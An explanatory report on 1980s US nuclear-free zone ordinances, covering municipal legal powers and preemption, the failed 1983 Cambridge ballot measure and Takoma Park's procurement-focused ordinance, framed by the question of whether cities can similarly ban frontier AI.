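# Nuclear-free zone ordinances in US cities, and whether cities can take similar stands on frontier AI

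## What a nuclear-free zone ordinance is and what power a US city has

A nuclear-free zone is a place whose government has declared nuclear weapons, and sometimes reactors or radioactive materials, unwelcome or unlawful there. In the 1980s more than 160 US cities and counties made themselves nuclear-free zones. Most did little more than hold a vote and put up a road sign, but some banned weapons work inside the city or stopped the city from buying from weapons makers. In 1990 a federal court struck down most of Oakland, California's law, which was one of the broadest. Cities have since turned their attention to artificial intelligence. In November 2026 the mayor of Bloomington, Indiana, vetoed a ban on superintelligence (hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks) that the city council had passed. Such bans raise much the same legal question as the 1980s laws did,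 which is how far a city can go in refusing a technology that the national government wants or tolerates.

*The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*, a 1990 law-review note, points out that many "nuclear-free zones" were not nuclear-free and were not meant to be. A zone might ban warheads but allow reactors, or the reverse. Not every zone was established by a vote. In Malibu, California, the honorary mayor, Martin Sheen, announced one himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oakland Set for Showdown With Washington Over Nuclear-Free Zone* (1989).

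The US zones developed alongside a larger campaign for a nuclear freeze. By 1980 relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had worsened and both governments were adding new missiles. That year Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed that the two governments agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and a mass movement formed around the proposal. In November 1980 the freeze won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Facing South (1982) reported that by September 1982, 276 city councils and 446 town meetings had endorsed some form of it. But only the US and Soviet governments could carry out a freeze, so a town that had endorsed one could do little more than wait for them to act.

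A town could enact a nuclear-free zone itself. Albert Donnay and Hans-Henning Averbeck of Nuclear Free America, the movement's clearinghouse in Baltimore, objected when a fellow activist confused the zones with another campaign. In the Center for Innovative Diplomacy's *Bulletin of Municipal Foreign Policy* (1988), they wrote that the zones were about "establishing binding local policy" far more than about sending Washington a message. *Nuclear war and the city* (Schregel, 2015) found a similar local focus among activists in Britain, New Zealand, West Germany and the United States, who described their towns both as probable targets in a nuclear war and as places where ordinary residents might have some say over defence.

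### Resolution, council ordinance, ballot initiative

A US city can declare a zone in three ways, and they differ a great deal in what they bind.

The City of San Diego's *City Council Resolutions and Ordinances* defines a council resolution as "a formal expression of opinion or intention". A resolution takes effect as soon as the council passes it and binds nobody outside the city government. The New York City Council approved a nonbinding resolution, according to the magazine RAIN.

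An ordinance is a law that can regulate or forbid what people do, as the City of Oak Harbor's *Ordinances & Resolutions* explains. Because an ordinance binds people, a council usually has to take more time to pass it. In San Diego, most ordinances need two public hearings and take effect 30 days after final passage. A mayor may also be able to veto an ordinance, as in Columbus, Ohio, where the council can override the veto with the same number of votes the measure originally needed. Chicago's nuclear-free zone, which the council passed unanimously in March 1986, was an ordinance. So was a much later one in Spokane, Washington, whose 2022 text appears in World BEYOND War's *Make Your Town a Nuclear-Free Zone*.

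In a ballot initiative, citizens draft the law themselves, collect signatures to put it on the ballot, and need a majority of voters instead of a majority of the council. If it passes, it normally becomes an ordinance with the same force as one from the council. *Creating Nuclear Free Communities* (Skinner, 1984) gives a first-hand account of an initiative in Ashland, Oregon. Six organisers led a drive that gathered 1,200 signatures despite considerable opposition from the mayor and a councillor, and the measure passed in November 1982 by 53 percent to 43 (RAIN, 1984). The initiative let activists go around an unwilling city hall, but it also meant that voters got whatever text the organisers had written. Skinner admitted that some of the opposition in Ashland focused on the wording, and that a lawyer's advice at the start would have prevented it.

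Some cities involved both voters and the council. Boulder's voters passed an initiative in November 1985 that instructed the council to write the ordinance, according to the city code in NuclearBan.US's *Nuclear Free Zone*. In Sebastopol, California, activists persuaded the council to vote 3 to 2 to put a measure on the ballot, and 73 percent of voters approved it in June 1986, according to the Sebastopol Times' *Remembering the fight to make Sebastopol a “nuclear-free zone”*.

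Donnay and Averbeck estimated that half of the 150 zones that existed by early 1988 had legal force. This is a campaign group's own count, but it is compatible with the Los Angeles Times' judgement a year later that most zones were symbolic gestures, because a binding law changes nothing in a town where nobody does what it forbids. The clearest case is Chicago, which formally surveyed more than 300 local firms that worked for the federal government and found none engaged in nuclear weapons work. Fresno, California, passed an ordinance that would ban weapons work only after a Soviet city had done so.

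### What the measures contain

The mildest tool is a declaration with road signs, which requires action only from the city workers who put them up. For some communities the signs were the whole policy, as DeNitto wrote of Leverett, Massachusetts, in *Nuclear-Free Zones*, a November 1984 newspaper feature. Chicago's ordinance had unusually thorough ceremonial requirements. According to the text reproduced in NuclearBan.US's *General Provisions*, the city must post signs at its recognised entrances and in City Hall, hold a yearly commemoration, and have the mayor report each year on enforcement.

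A ban on weapons work applies to private parties: companies, universities, laboratories and their employees. What it covers depends almost entirely on its definitions. Oakland's ordinance covered any work whose purpose was to develop, test, produce, possess, maintain or store nuclear weapons or their components. Any part whose main function was to help a nuclear weapon operate counted as a component, even if it was not radioactive. An electronics workshop that knowingly made guidance parts for nuclear weapons would therefore have counted as a weapons maker. Under a proposal that went to voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 1984, the test was whether nuclear weapons were "a major purpose" of the work. *A step towards ending the arms race* (Schwartz, 1984) quoted that wording while urging a yes vote.

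Drafters also had to decide whether to include the federal government. Oakland's definition of a "person" took in government agencies. Chicago exempted the federal government and gave private firms two years to wind down. I

n Hawaii County the issue arose over an actual ship. After a dispute about a nuclear warship's visit to Hilo Harbor, the county council amended its ordinance in July 1984 to exempt the US military, and in November 1986 voters refused, by 65 percent to 35, to restore the original version.

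Limits on transport and storage affect hauliers, warehouses, waste handlers and the armed forces. Sebastopol's ordinance forbids anyone to move a nuclear weapon through the town. Oakland's limits were weaker than its reputation suggests. Its ordinance banned the storage of hazardous radioactive materials, but for shipments on city streets it mainly required advance notice so that residents would know about them.

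A procurement ban forbids a city to buy from, or contract with, a specified class of companies. It binds only the city's own purchasing staff, but a company can lose business even if it has no plant nearby. Few nuclear-free zones had such a ban. Donnay and Averbeck counted ten cities and counties that barred contracts or investments in early 1988, and the Los Angeles Times reported about fifteen that barred contracts in 1989. Marin County, California, shows why these bans are harder to enforce than to pass. After voters approved a zone there in 1986, county officials kept buying IBM and General Electric products through independent distributors until the county's supervisors closed that loophole in December 1987. By then the county's Peace Commission had listed eleven barred manufacturers that the county had previously bought from, including Ford, General Motors and Motorola. The ban affected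 ordinary purchases because large weapons contractors also make cars, computers and radios.

An investment rule applies the same restriction to the city's savings and binds its treasurer. It can be difficult to decide which investments the rule should cover. Marin's ordinance did not mention US Treasury bills, but some of its supporters argued that the federal government is a nuclear weapons contractor, and in December 1987 the county's auditor-controller cut Treasury holdings from 40 percent of the county's portfolio to 4 percent.

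### Where a city's power comes from

The US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states and does not mention cities. A city gets its powers from its state. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court called cities "convenient agencies" that a state could abolish at will.

*Intrastate Preemption* (Diller, 2007) traces how states came to give cities more power. For much of the nineteenth century, courts followed Dillon's Rule, named after the Iowa judge John F. Dillon. Under this rule, a city could do only what the state had expressly allowed or what its existence as a city required, and courts resolved any reasonable doubt against the city. A few states still work this way. In Virginia, Arlington County lost a case in 2000 over health benefits for its employees' unmarried partners because the state had not given it the power to provide them, even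 though the county had not contradicted any state law.

Most states now have some form of home rule, which lets cities govern their own affairs without asking the state's permission for each law. Early versions covered only "local" matters, and judges often read that word narrowly. Reformers in the 1950s and 1960s therefore proposed giving cities any power the state had unless the legislature took it away. Diller reports that this became the majority approach.

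The most important power that home rule gives a city is the police power, which is the power to make reasonable rules for public health, safety, order and welfare. Cities use it to ban smoking, and they used it to create the stricter nuclear-free zones. Boulder's council declared weapons work "inimical to the public peace, health, safety, welfare and morals" of its people. Oakland's ordinance opened with findings about radiation, the environment and the city's economic well-being before it addressed the arms race.

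### How a higher government can override a city

Preemption is the rule that a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law on the same matter. Federal and state law can both preempt a city's, but cities run into state preemption most often. A legislature can preempt expressly, by writing that cities may not regulate some subject, or courts can find that it did so by implication. Seattle once set the legal blood-alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08 while Washington state's limit was 0.10, so a driver at 0.09 broke the city's law but not the state's. The state's supreme court struck down the city's limit in 1995. Such cases are hard to predict because courts use vague tests, such as whether the city forbids what the state permits, and, in Diller's view, apply them inconsistently. California's supreme court, for instance, let Los Angeles keep its own restrictions on spray paint.

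A nuclear-free zone ordinance can conflict with state purchasing law. State statutes require many purchases to go to the "lowest responsible bidder," and Borchers and Dauer argued in *Taming the New Breed of Nuclear Free Zone Ordinances* (1988) that a city breaks this duty when it blacklists weapons makers.

Federal preemption comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution and valid federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land". A federal statute can displace a local law in two ways.

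When Congress occupies a whole field of regulation, any local law in that field fails, even if it is sensible and people could easily obey both sets of rules. Nuclear safety is the standard example. The Atomic Energy Act lets states and cities regulate nuclear activities only for purposes "other than protection against radiation hazards". *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a 1979 article, describes how a federal court voided New York City's attempt to bar a reactor at Columbia University. But in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that stopped new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to put their waste, because the state's declared reason was economic. The Court accepted that reason, though one could suspect that safety was the real motive. This put cities that wanted nuclear-free zones in an awkward position, because danger to health was the best reason they could give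 under state law but, where the danger was radiation, about the worst under the Atomic Energy Act.

If Congress has not taken over a field, federal law overrides a local law only where the two conflict. They conflict when nobody could obey both, or when the local law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. This test applied to the transport of hazardous materials in the 1980s. If a federal rule had required gas tankers to carry a warning sign and a city had banned the sign, drivers could not have obeyed both, and the city's rule would have given way. Rhode Island required trucks carrying liquefied natural gas to have two-way radios. Drivers could comply while following every federal rule, and a federal court upheld the requirement in 1982.

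When a local law protects health or safety, judges are supposed to assume that Congress did not mean to preempt it unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". One practical reason is that if a court wrongly lets a local law stand, Congress can correct the mistake with an explicit statute.

That assumption is weaker in matters of national defence. The Constitution itself gives the federal government the war powers, which cover defence and the armed forces, and the Supreme Court has called the power to raise armies "broad and sweeping". A judge who gives that phrase full weight can rule against a city without finding a particular statute that conflicts with its ordinance. The judge in the Oakland case relied on the war powers to strike down the city's ban on weapons work.

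Ashland's organisers worried about the Supremacy Clause in 1982. Their lawyers told them that the national government could override the ordinance, but that this possibility did not make it unconstitutional. A reader who wrote to RAIN's *Letters* (1984) asked what the point was of "such a puny ordinance" if Washington could ignore it. The lawyers' advice was probably too reassuring, since a local law that conflicts with a valid federal one is invalid even if the federal government has not acted against it. Someone still has to challenge the local law in court, however, and the Justice Department did not sue any nuclear-free zone until September 1989, when it filed its complaint against Oakland.

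## The first zones and the Cambridge vote, up to November 1983

Local governments in Japan and Britain declared nuclear-free zones before any US town did. A few Japanese municipalities adopted anti-nuclear declarations in the late 1950s, but the practice became common only in the 1980s. Fuchu-cho, a town on the edge of Hiroshima, passed its declaration unanimously on 25 March 1982. Residents, many of them survivors of the atomic bombing, had asked for it, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Non-nuclear municipalities in Japan support abolition efforts*. A column from the center lists Fuchu-cho among the first Japanese towns to take up the movement from Europe.

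### Manchester and the British councils

On 5 November 1980, Manchester City Council passed a resolution asking the British government not to make or station nuclear weapons inside the city. The text appears in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *Nuclear Free Scotland* (1982), a manual for campaigners. In the resolution, the council conceded that its proposals would have "little meaning on their own" and appealed to every other council in Great Britain to make a similar statement.

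Manchester later called itself the world's first nuclear-free city, in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Responses from Manchester City Council*. The Japanese declarations of the 1950s make that doubtful, and Manchester may not have been the first in England either. Lord Brockway told the House of Lords in February 1981 that South Yorkshire had declared a zone in October 1980, according to Hansard (1981), the record of parliamentary debates. However, Yorkshire CND's *The Loss of Nuclear Free Local Authorities* dates that declaration to 1981.

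Manchester did the most to spread the idea, by sending its resolution to all the other councils. Seven had adopted it by the time Brockway spoke. Yorkshire CND reports that by the end of 1982 more than 150 councils had declared zones, and that over 60 percent of the people of England, Scotland and Wales lived in them.

The Earl of Avon, answering Brockway for the government, said ministers were responsible for national security and would take whatever steps they thought necessary. Another peer asked whether the zones had notified Moscow.

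The councils could not overrule the government on where to put missiles, but the government needed their help with civil defence. County and regional councils had to plan for a nuclear attack, ran the bunkers and took part in national exercises. When the government proposed an exercise called Hard Rock for late 1982, 20 councils refused and seven more offered only limited help. The government postponed it indefinitely. In Wales, where all eight county councils had declared against nuclear weapons by February 1982, Mid Glamorgan abandoned work on a £400,000 bunker after local protests.

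New regulations in December 1983 told councils to provide emergency centres, train staff, join exercises and keep their plans up to date. The zone councils resisted at first and then moved towards doing the minimum, according to the Wellcome Collection's catalogue. They drew up "planning assumptions" about what an attack would do to their areas, partly to give a more realistic picture and partly to delay.

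Many British declarations changed nothing. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament complained in its manual that the wording of some motions let councils pass them as merely "a symbolic act". It advised activists to follow up with motions that ordered a named official to act. Stirling District Council did something similar when it resolved to investigate every installation and factory in its area that might help prepare for nuclear war. Chicago later surveyed its federal contractors in much the same way. The British councils formed a national network at a conference in Manchester in 1981. It lasted until January 2026, when subscriptions from its shrinking membership no longer covered its costs, according to its final press release (Nuclear Free Local Authorities, 2026).

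### Garrett Park and the first US zones

The first known US declaration of a nuclear-free zone came from Garrett Park, Maryland, a 123-acre suburb about 15 miles from the White House. Its residents voted 245 to 46 for a resolution banning the transport, storage and manufacture of nuclear weapons in the town. *Town in Maryland votes itself nuclear-free zone* (Christian Science Monitor, 5 May 1982) reported the result and said the ban was believed to be the first by an American town.

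Takoma Park, Maryland, which some accounts call the first US nuclear-free zone, passed its ordinance on 12 December 1983, 19 months after Garrett Park acted. Voters in Ashland, Oregon, had also adopted a binding ordinance in November 1982, and UPI (1983) counted 32 other US zones when it reported Takoma Park's vote. The Takoma Park ordinance's backers made the narrower claim that theirs was the first city to forbid investing its own money in companies that made nuclear weapons. The City of Takoma Park's *Honoring the Forty Year Anniversary of Takoma Park's Nuclear-Free Zone* (2023) repeats this claim. UPI's evidence for it was a statement from the town's own campaign group, but none of the earlier measures described here had such a rule.

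Most of these early measures were short. Leverett, Massachusetts, declared in 1983 that no one could design, produce or deploy nuclear weapons in the town, according to NuclearBan.US.

Nuclear Free America, the Baltimore clearinghouse, connected these campaigns. It offered model texts to local groups, published a newsletter, The New Abolitionist, and kept a register of zones that gave reporters a national picture. In Physics Today's *Cambridge nixes ban on nuclear-weapons activity*, published in January 1984, a spokesman for the group said that 31 communities had declared zones and that campaigns were under way in 40 more. Only ten of the 31 measures were legally binding, and none had disrupted existing weapons work.

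### The Cambridge ballot question

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), would have been the first US city to shut down weapons work already under way there. The city had a record of opposing nuclear weapons. In 1981 its council became the first local body to reject federal civil-defence programmes, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Petition Drive Begun for Nuclear Vote* (1983). In November 1981 its voters approved a non-binding question that told the council to ask the state's members of Congress for a freeze on further development of nuclear weapons "in the city of Cambridge". The Harvard Crimson's *Deciding the City's Foreign Policy* (1981) printed the wording.

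The 1983 measure, the Nuclear Free Cambridge Act, would have been binding on every person and institution in the city, including universities. Its main clause, which Harvard's president, Derek Bok, quoted in an open letter, *Bok's Letter on Referendum* (1983), prohibited any work whose purpose was the "research, development, testing, evaluation, production, maintenance, storage, transportation" or disposal of nuclear weapons or their components. The act exempted nuclear medicine and basic research that was not mainly aimed at developing nuclear weapons. Firms would have had about two years to switch to other work. After that, each violation could have brought a fine of up to $5,000 and 60 days in jail, and Cambridge residents could have sued violators.

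The Christian Science Monitor's *Initiative to halt local nuclear-weapons development fails in Cambridge, Mass* (1983) describes how the organisers first had about 60 local firms in mind, but the campaign soon centred on one, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. Draper had separated from MIT during the Vietnam War and designed guidance systems for the MX and Trident II missiles. It employed about 1,800 people, and the act would have affected the jobs of about 1,500. Press estimates of its defence contracts ranged from $100 million to $140 million.

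Draper tried to keep the question off the ballot. The organisers, a local task force backed by the peace group Mobilization for Survival, had to collect at least 4,000 signatures, and Draper's lawyers went before a state commission to challenge those they submitted. In August 1983 the city council tied four to four on whether to put the question to voters. The ninth councillor, David Sullivan, supported the measure but abstained because he worked for the state office that oversaw elections. The organisers then went to the state's highest court, arguing that the council had no right to hold back a valid petition, and Draper joined the case on the council's side. While the case was pending, the State Ethics Commission ruled that Sullivan could vote, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Nuke Free Referendum Moves Ahead*. The question went to voters on 8 November.

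Draper also organised an opposition group, Citizens Against Research Bans, chaired by the Harvard historian Ernest May. The name shifted attention from missiles to academic freedom. Bok made the academic case most fully in his letter. As far as he knew, nobody at Harvard was developing nuclear weapons, but he thought it dangerous for any government to forbid a line of research on the grounds that its results might do harm. The act would have stopped work on safer weapons as well as deadlier ones. He also argued that it was too vague for a criminal law and might even cover professors who studied arms control.

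Martha Field, a Harvard law professor, replied in *Nuclear Free* (1983) that the act's exclusion for basic research plainly protected arms-control work. Her reply did not fully answer Bok, who had quoted the same exclusion and objected that some arms-control work was not "basic research". The drafters could have avoided the dispute by explicitly exempting arms-control research.

The Harvard Crimson's *Anti-Nuke Free* (1983) reports that Draper's vice-president, Joseph O'Connor, made a blunter case to a student club. He said the act could destroy the laboratory and put all 1,800 employees out of work. He called its title "a hoax", saying that nobody built or stored nuclear weapons in Cambridge, and argued that the Constitution left national defence to the federal government. If the act passed, Draper planned to join MIT, Harvard and others in challenging it in federal court. *Draper Staff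 Opposes Nuclear Free Referendum* (Gomez, 1983) reports that Draper employees filled the room with signs at the last public forum before the vote. One sign read "The Kremlin wants Draper Labs shut down".

Supporters answered the jobs argument. In a letter to The Harvard Crimson, *Support Nuclear Free Cambridge* (1983), a group of computer professionals including Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT pointed out that only 180 of Draper's employees lived in the city. They thought two years was long enough for the laboratory to find other contracts. If it left instead, they expected the technology firms expanding around Kendall Square to take over its building and hire any available workers. They also wanted to show Washington that Americans opposed the arms race, and compared the ban to a ban on research into better methods of torture.

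The act's opponents raised far more money than its supporters. Citizens Against Research Bans raised $540,000, half of it from outside Massachusetts, according to the campaign finance report described in The Harvard Crimson's *Corporations Helped Halt Nuclear Free Cambridge* (1983). Supporters of the act raised about $35,000. Donors to the opposition included General Dynamics, Honeywell and Rockwell International. AT&T gave $5,000, which its spokesman called a business expense. Litton, a California maker of missile navigation systems, was concerned about its partners in Cambridge and about a city council closer to home that was considering a similar law. Five Harvard students complained in *Money Talks* (1983), citing the New York Times, that the opposition had paid for direct mail, a telephone bank and "massive television advertising".

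The act lost by 17,331 votes to 11,667, or 59.7 percent to 40.3. About two-thirds of the city's voters took part, and The Harvard Crimson's *Fifty Percent Cast Ballots in City* (1985) attributed that turnout mostly to the ballot questions.

### Why the Cambridge measure lost

Measures that threatened no one's job did much better. On the same day, neighbouring Somerville approved a nuclear-free zone by 9,388 votes to 6,919, according to the City of Somerville. The Somerville question was only advisory, but it was almost as broad as the Cambridge one, covering the design and production of weapons and of devices whose main function was to help a weapon operate. A week later the city council of Madison, Wisconsin, voted 14 to 7 for an ordinance that used zoning law to ban weapons production, though the city had none. In 1984 Northampton, Massachusetts, voted 9,936 to 3,118 for an advisory question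 asking Congress and the president to declare the city a nuclear-free zone, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts.

Cambridge's measure differed from most of these in that it was binding and would have ended existing weapons work. Ashland's ordinance was also binding but threatened no such work, and it passed, so legal force by itself was not enough to defeat a measure at the polls.

The threat to jobs mattered in Cambridge, probably because it prompted an opposition campaign and not because voters feared for their own pay. Only 180 Draper employees lived in the city, and the act lost by 5,664 votes. The same jobs were at risk in June, when a poll commissioned by Draper found voters two to one in favour of the act. The main change between June and November was the opposition campaign. The act threatened Draper's business, so the laboratory had a strong reason to organise against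 it, and contractors in other states had a reason to help pay. A declaration that would cause no financial loss doesn't give anyone a comparable reason to oppose it.

It is harder to say how much of the swing came from the money and how much from the arguments. *Money Talks*, written by students, argued that corporations had bought the result. O'Connor gave much of the credit to Bok and to MIT's president, Paul Gray. Once they came out against the act, he said, liberals who supported a nuclear freeze "felt less guilty" about voting no. O'Connor had an interest in playing down the spending, but his explanation is plausible because the city had approved a freeze question two years earlier. The act's wording also helped him, because the two presidents would have had much less to object to in a law that covered only production.

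Measures also lost where they posed no threat to local jobs. In Vermont's town meetings on the nuclear freeze, Tedford, a reporter for the Burlington Free Press, counted 129 towns in favour and 18 against. Franklin rejected the freeze by 113 votes to 11 and Danville by 152 to 73. The freeze measure was a request to Washington and put no local employer at risk, so most voters in the towns that rejected it presumably just disagreed with it. In 1986, voters in Hawaii County refused to restore a ban that covered the US military, in a dispute that had begun over a visiting warship. In Cambridge, by contrast, the measure started with a large lead and lost it after a major employer organised against it.

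Mobilization for Survival said it would try again in 1985. In 1984 Cambridge did restrict the defence work of another local firm, Arthur D. Little, through a public-health rule on hazardous chemical agents, and the courts upheld the rule.

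## Takoma Park's ordinance of December 1983

The city council of Takoma Park, Maryland, passed an ordinance that mostly restricted the city government, five weeks after Cambridge voters rejected a ban that threatened a large employer. Takoma Park borders Washington and is largely residential, with nearly 18,000 people in 2.4 square miles, according to the City of Takoma Park's *Support Senate Joint Resolution 4* (2026). A ban on making nuclear weapons there was unlikely to close a factory. But the city bought goods from large manufacturers, some of which also made weapons, and the ordinance made it harder to buy from those companies.

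### How the council came to pass it

Sam Abbott, the mayor from 1980 to 1985, led an activist city government. Historic Takoma, a local history group, credits his term with rent stabilisation, citizen advisory committees and a declaration of sanctuary for political refugees. The city had already endorsed a nuclear freeze and opposed "crisis relocation", the federal plan to move people away from likely targets if nuclear war seemed close.

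The Takoma Park Nuclear Freeze Task Force, a residents' group, backed the ordinance. Its sponsors introduced it the day after the broadcast of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas. Councilman Carl Iddings, a cosponsor, told UPI that the timing was appropriate because of the film and especially because the city was celebrating its centennial. At the hearing, eight-year-old Joshua Leavy told the council he was scared to grow up on a planet threatened by a nuclear fireball. The Democratic Socialists of America and Psychologists for Social Responsibility sent speakers in support. According to a 2023 city proclamation, Peace Corps veterans also testified, and hundreds of residents supported the measure.

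UPI quoted one opponent, a resident named Joe Learner, who asked whether the city would forbid someone to design a device that could call missiles back after launch. Derek Bok had raised a similar objection in Cambridge. The ordinance covered any device whose primary function was to "contribute to the operation of a nuclear weapon", and a lawyer could have argued either way about whether that included a recall device. The council passed the ordinance unanimously.

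Sources give different dates for the ordinance. GreenPolicy360's *Takoma Park, MD Nuclear Free Zone Act*, which reproduces the text from an old page on the city's website, gives 8 December 1983. UPI reported on Tuesday 13 December that the council had acted on Monday, and the city's proclamation also gives 12 December. The later date is almost certainly right, because a news report from the following day is better evidence than a heading on a later copy.

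### What was new about it

The city has described the ordinance's place in history in several incompatible ways. Its draft resolution of July 2024, *Calling for a Global Effort to Prevent Nuclear War*, wrongly called Takoma Park the first municipality in the country to become a nuclear-free zone. UPI counted Takoma Park as the fourth zone in Maryland, after Garrett Park, Sykesville and the village of Wilde Lake in Columbia.

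The city also softened its narrower claim that it was the first to prohibit municipal investments in weapons makers. By August 2024, the City of Takoma Park's *TKPK Nuclear-Free Zone* (2024) described it as "one of the first" to do so.

Both versions of the investment claim overstate the law, because the 1983 ordinance did not prohibit any investment or require the city to sell one. It directed the city administrator to work with the task force and other citizen groups on a "socially responsible investment policy", and to submit the proposal to the mayor and council. The drafters evidently expected a policy to follow, since they wrote of its "consideration and implementation".

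The current code is weaker still, requiring only that the council "shall consider" such a policy, so a council that considered one and voted it down would have complied. The ban on contracts with weapons makers also wouldn't normally cover a bank that only lends to them. This helps explain how the city could keep its money for years at SunTrust and then Truist, as the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear complains in *Keep Takoma Park nuclear-free!*.

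The ordinance's main novelty was probably its procurement ban. The task force claimed that no earlier zone had rules on a city's finances, which is plausible because few of those zones were legally binding. Takoma Park also required its suppliers to swear that they did not make nuclear weapons, so the ban could have an effect even though the city had no weapons plant.

### The law as the council passed it

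The ordinance opened with the council's findings that there was no adequate way to protect residents in a nuclear war, and that money spent on weapons was unavailable for schools, housing and health care. The council argued that the United States should lead the way out of the arms race and that an "emphatic expression of the feelings" of citizens and local governments could help. It also invoked the Nuremberg Principles, which hold individuals responsible for crimes against humanity, and wrote that the community wanted to end its complicity in preparing for nuclear war. The council was open about wanting to influence national policy, whereas Oakland's later ordinance put local health and economic concerns first.

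The ban on weapons work took effect at once, without the two-year grace period in the Cambridge measure. Nobody could produce, transport, store, process, dispose of or use nuclear weapons in the city, or bring in equipment or components for those purposes. A separate clause barred companies, universities and laboratories from starting weapons work there. It listed activities from development and testing to disposal, but not research, which had caused much of the trouble in Cambridge.

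The procurement ban did include research. The city could not grant a contract "for any purpose" to a company that knowingly researched, developed, made, maintained, stored, moved or disposed of nuclear weapons or their components. A company that made missile parts in California, for example, could not sell Takoma Park even unrelated goods such as typewriters.

To enforce this, the city required each contractor to give the city clerk a notarized statement that it did no such work. The city had to mention this requirement whenever it invited bids. The statements spared a small staff from investigating every supplier. But each one covered only the company that signed the contract, so an independent dealer who made nothing could truthfully sign it and then sell the city a weapons maker's goods. Officials in Marin County, California, later used the same loophole.

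The exclusions protected nuclear medicine, smoke detectors, luminous watches and other uses unrelated to weapons. The council added that nothing in the ordinance should infringe First Amendment rights or "the power of Congress to provide for the common defense".

It is unclear how much of the weapons ban survives that disclaimer. Nearly all nuclear weapons work in the United States is done for the federal government with money from Congress. If a judge read the disclaimer broadly, a firm with a Pentagon contract could claim an exemption, and the ban would apply to almost nobody. Read narrowly, the disclaimer only acknowledges that a city cannot override Congress's defence powers, which would be true without it. Either way, it gave the city a reply to anyone who accused it of obstructing national defence. It probably did little to weaken the procurement ban, since a city can refuse to buy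 a company's typewriters without stopping Congress from buying its missiles.

A first violation carried a fine of $100, and each day the violation continued after a citation counted as a separate offence. The ordinance banned both the manufacture and the use of nuclear weapons, and on paper the same fine would have applied to either.

The residents' right to sue was a more serious means of enforcement. The city, any citizen or any other "aggrieved party" could ask a court for an injunction to stop a violation. The ordinance entitled anyone who obtained an injunction to attorney's fees and costs, but gave no such right to a defendant who won. The right to sue mattered most for the procurement ban, because the city itself was the most likely violator and its officials might be slow to act against their own purchases.

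The ordinance also required the mayor and council to send copies each year to the US president, the Soviet premier, the ambassadors of the nuclear powers and the secretary-general of the United Nations, among others. They had to choose a Soviet town of about 17,000 people, preferably within 20 miles of Moscow, and urge it to do the same.

### What the current code adds

The current law, Chapter 14.04 of the Takoma Park city code, is longer than the 1983 ordinance and much more detailed about purchasing.

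| Subject | Ordinance of 1983 | Current code |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons work | Bans production, transport, storage, processing, disposal and use; does not list research | Bans "production", defined to include research, design, transport and storage |
| Investments | City administrator must propose a policy | Council must consider a policy |
| Goods from independent dealers | No rule | Barred if a weapons producer made them |
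| Products the city already owns | No rule | City must phase them out |
| Waiver | None | Council may grant one after a search, public notice and a hearing |
| Used goods | No rule | Exempt in some cases |
| Common-defence disclaimer | Yes | Yes |

The code also changed some definitions. The 1983 ordinance defined a nuclear weapon as any device whose explosion came from fission or fusion. The code now defines it as a device whose "sole purpose" is to destroy life and property by such an explosion. This wording is riskier, because a manufacturer could argue that a warhead's purpose is to deter war. The definition of a component is now more specific, covering anything knowingly and intentionally designed to contribute to a weapon's operation, launch, guidance, delivery or detonation. A recall device like the one Learner imagined would affect a missile's guidance, so the current wording seems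 more likely to forbid it. A 2005 amendment added high-level nuclear waste to the code's purpose and findings, but the ban still covers only weapons.

It is unclear when the council added the purchasing rules, but they predate 2005. The city was phasing out some products by late 1989, which is weak evidence that at least some of the rules were in place by then. Even under the 1983 text alone, the city would gradually have stopped using a barred manufacturer's products as they wore out.

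### The citizen committee

A residents' group, the Nuclear-Free Takoma Park Committee, oversaw the law for many years. Dyballa and Cornbrooks (2024), in *Ordinance Amending the City Code to Remove Provisions*, described the committee as part of the original act, but the 1983 text includes no such committee. The text gives the Nuclear Freeze Task Force a part in drafting the investment policy and assigns no citizen group to oversee purchases.

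*Second Reading Ordinance* (Dyballa, Kostiuk and Searcy, 2021) sets out the committee's rules as they stood before the council revised them that year. The mayor appointed seven residents, with the council's approval, to two-year terms. Together they needed experience in science, research, finance, law, peace and ethics. They reviewed the city's contracts and investments and could look into any suspected weapons work. They also ran public education and were supposed to propose the investment policy within six months of the committee's creation.

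The committee's most important routine job was to prepare an annual list of nuclear weapons producers. The legal definition of a producer covers companies whose weapons work may be several subsidiaries away from the product a city wants to buy. A purchasing clerk could hardly trace those links for each order, so in practice the city would largely rely on the list to decide which companies to avoid, although the ban also applied to producers that were not on it.

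The committee could recommend against a waiver but could not veto one, and the council could go ahead if it received no advice within 30 days. Beyond Nuclear nevertheless credits independent citizen oversight for the ordinance's reputation as the "gold standard" of such laws. The group was not neutral, since two of its staff had served on the committee, but its argument has some merit because the committee gave a few residents an ongoing duty to check purchases that the council might have preferred to overlook. In January 2024, the council moved to remove the committee from the code and left its remaining work to city staff.

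### Replacing a police car

The procurement ban affected the city's police cars. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 1989 that Takoma Park was phasing out those made by General Motors, which the newspaper described as a large defence contractor.

City staff first need to know whether General Motors is a nuclear weapons producer. The definition includes companies that make nuclear weapons or their components, the parents and subsidiaries of those companies, and federal agencies. Since a component does not have to be radioactive, a subsidiary that makes missile guidance parts is apparently enough to make General Motors a producer. Staff would consult the list of producers. The committee used to help draw up the list, but the council now chooses an outside source for it each year.

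If General Motors is a producer, the city cannot knowingly sign a contract with it, or get around the ban by buying from a local dealership. The dealer could truthfully swear that it makes no weapons, but the code separately forbids the city to buy or lease a producer's products "directly or indirectly", which closes the gap in the 1983 text.

The code requires the city to phase out the General Motors cars it already has but sets no deadline. If nobody else can supply a part or repair, the city may buy it from General Motors for the rest of a car's normal useful life. The city can therefore keep a patrol car running until it wears out, and the ban takes full effect only when the city needs a new car.

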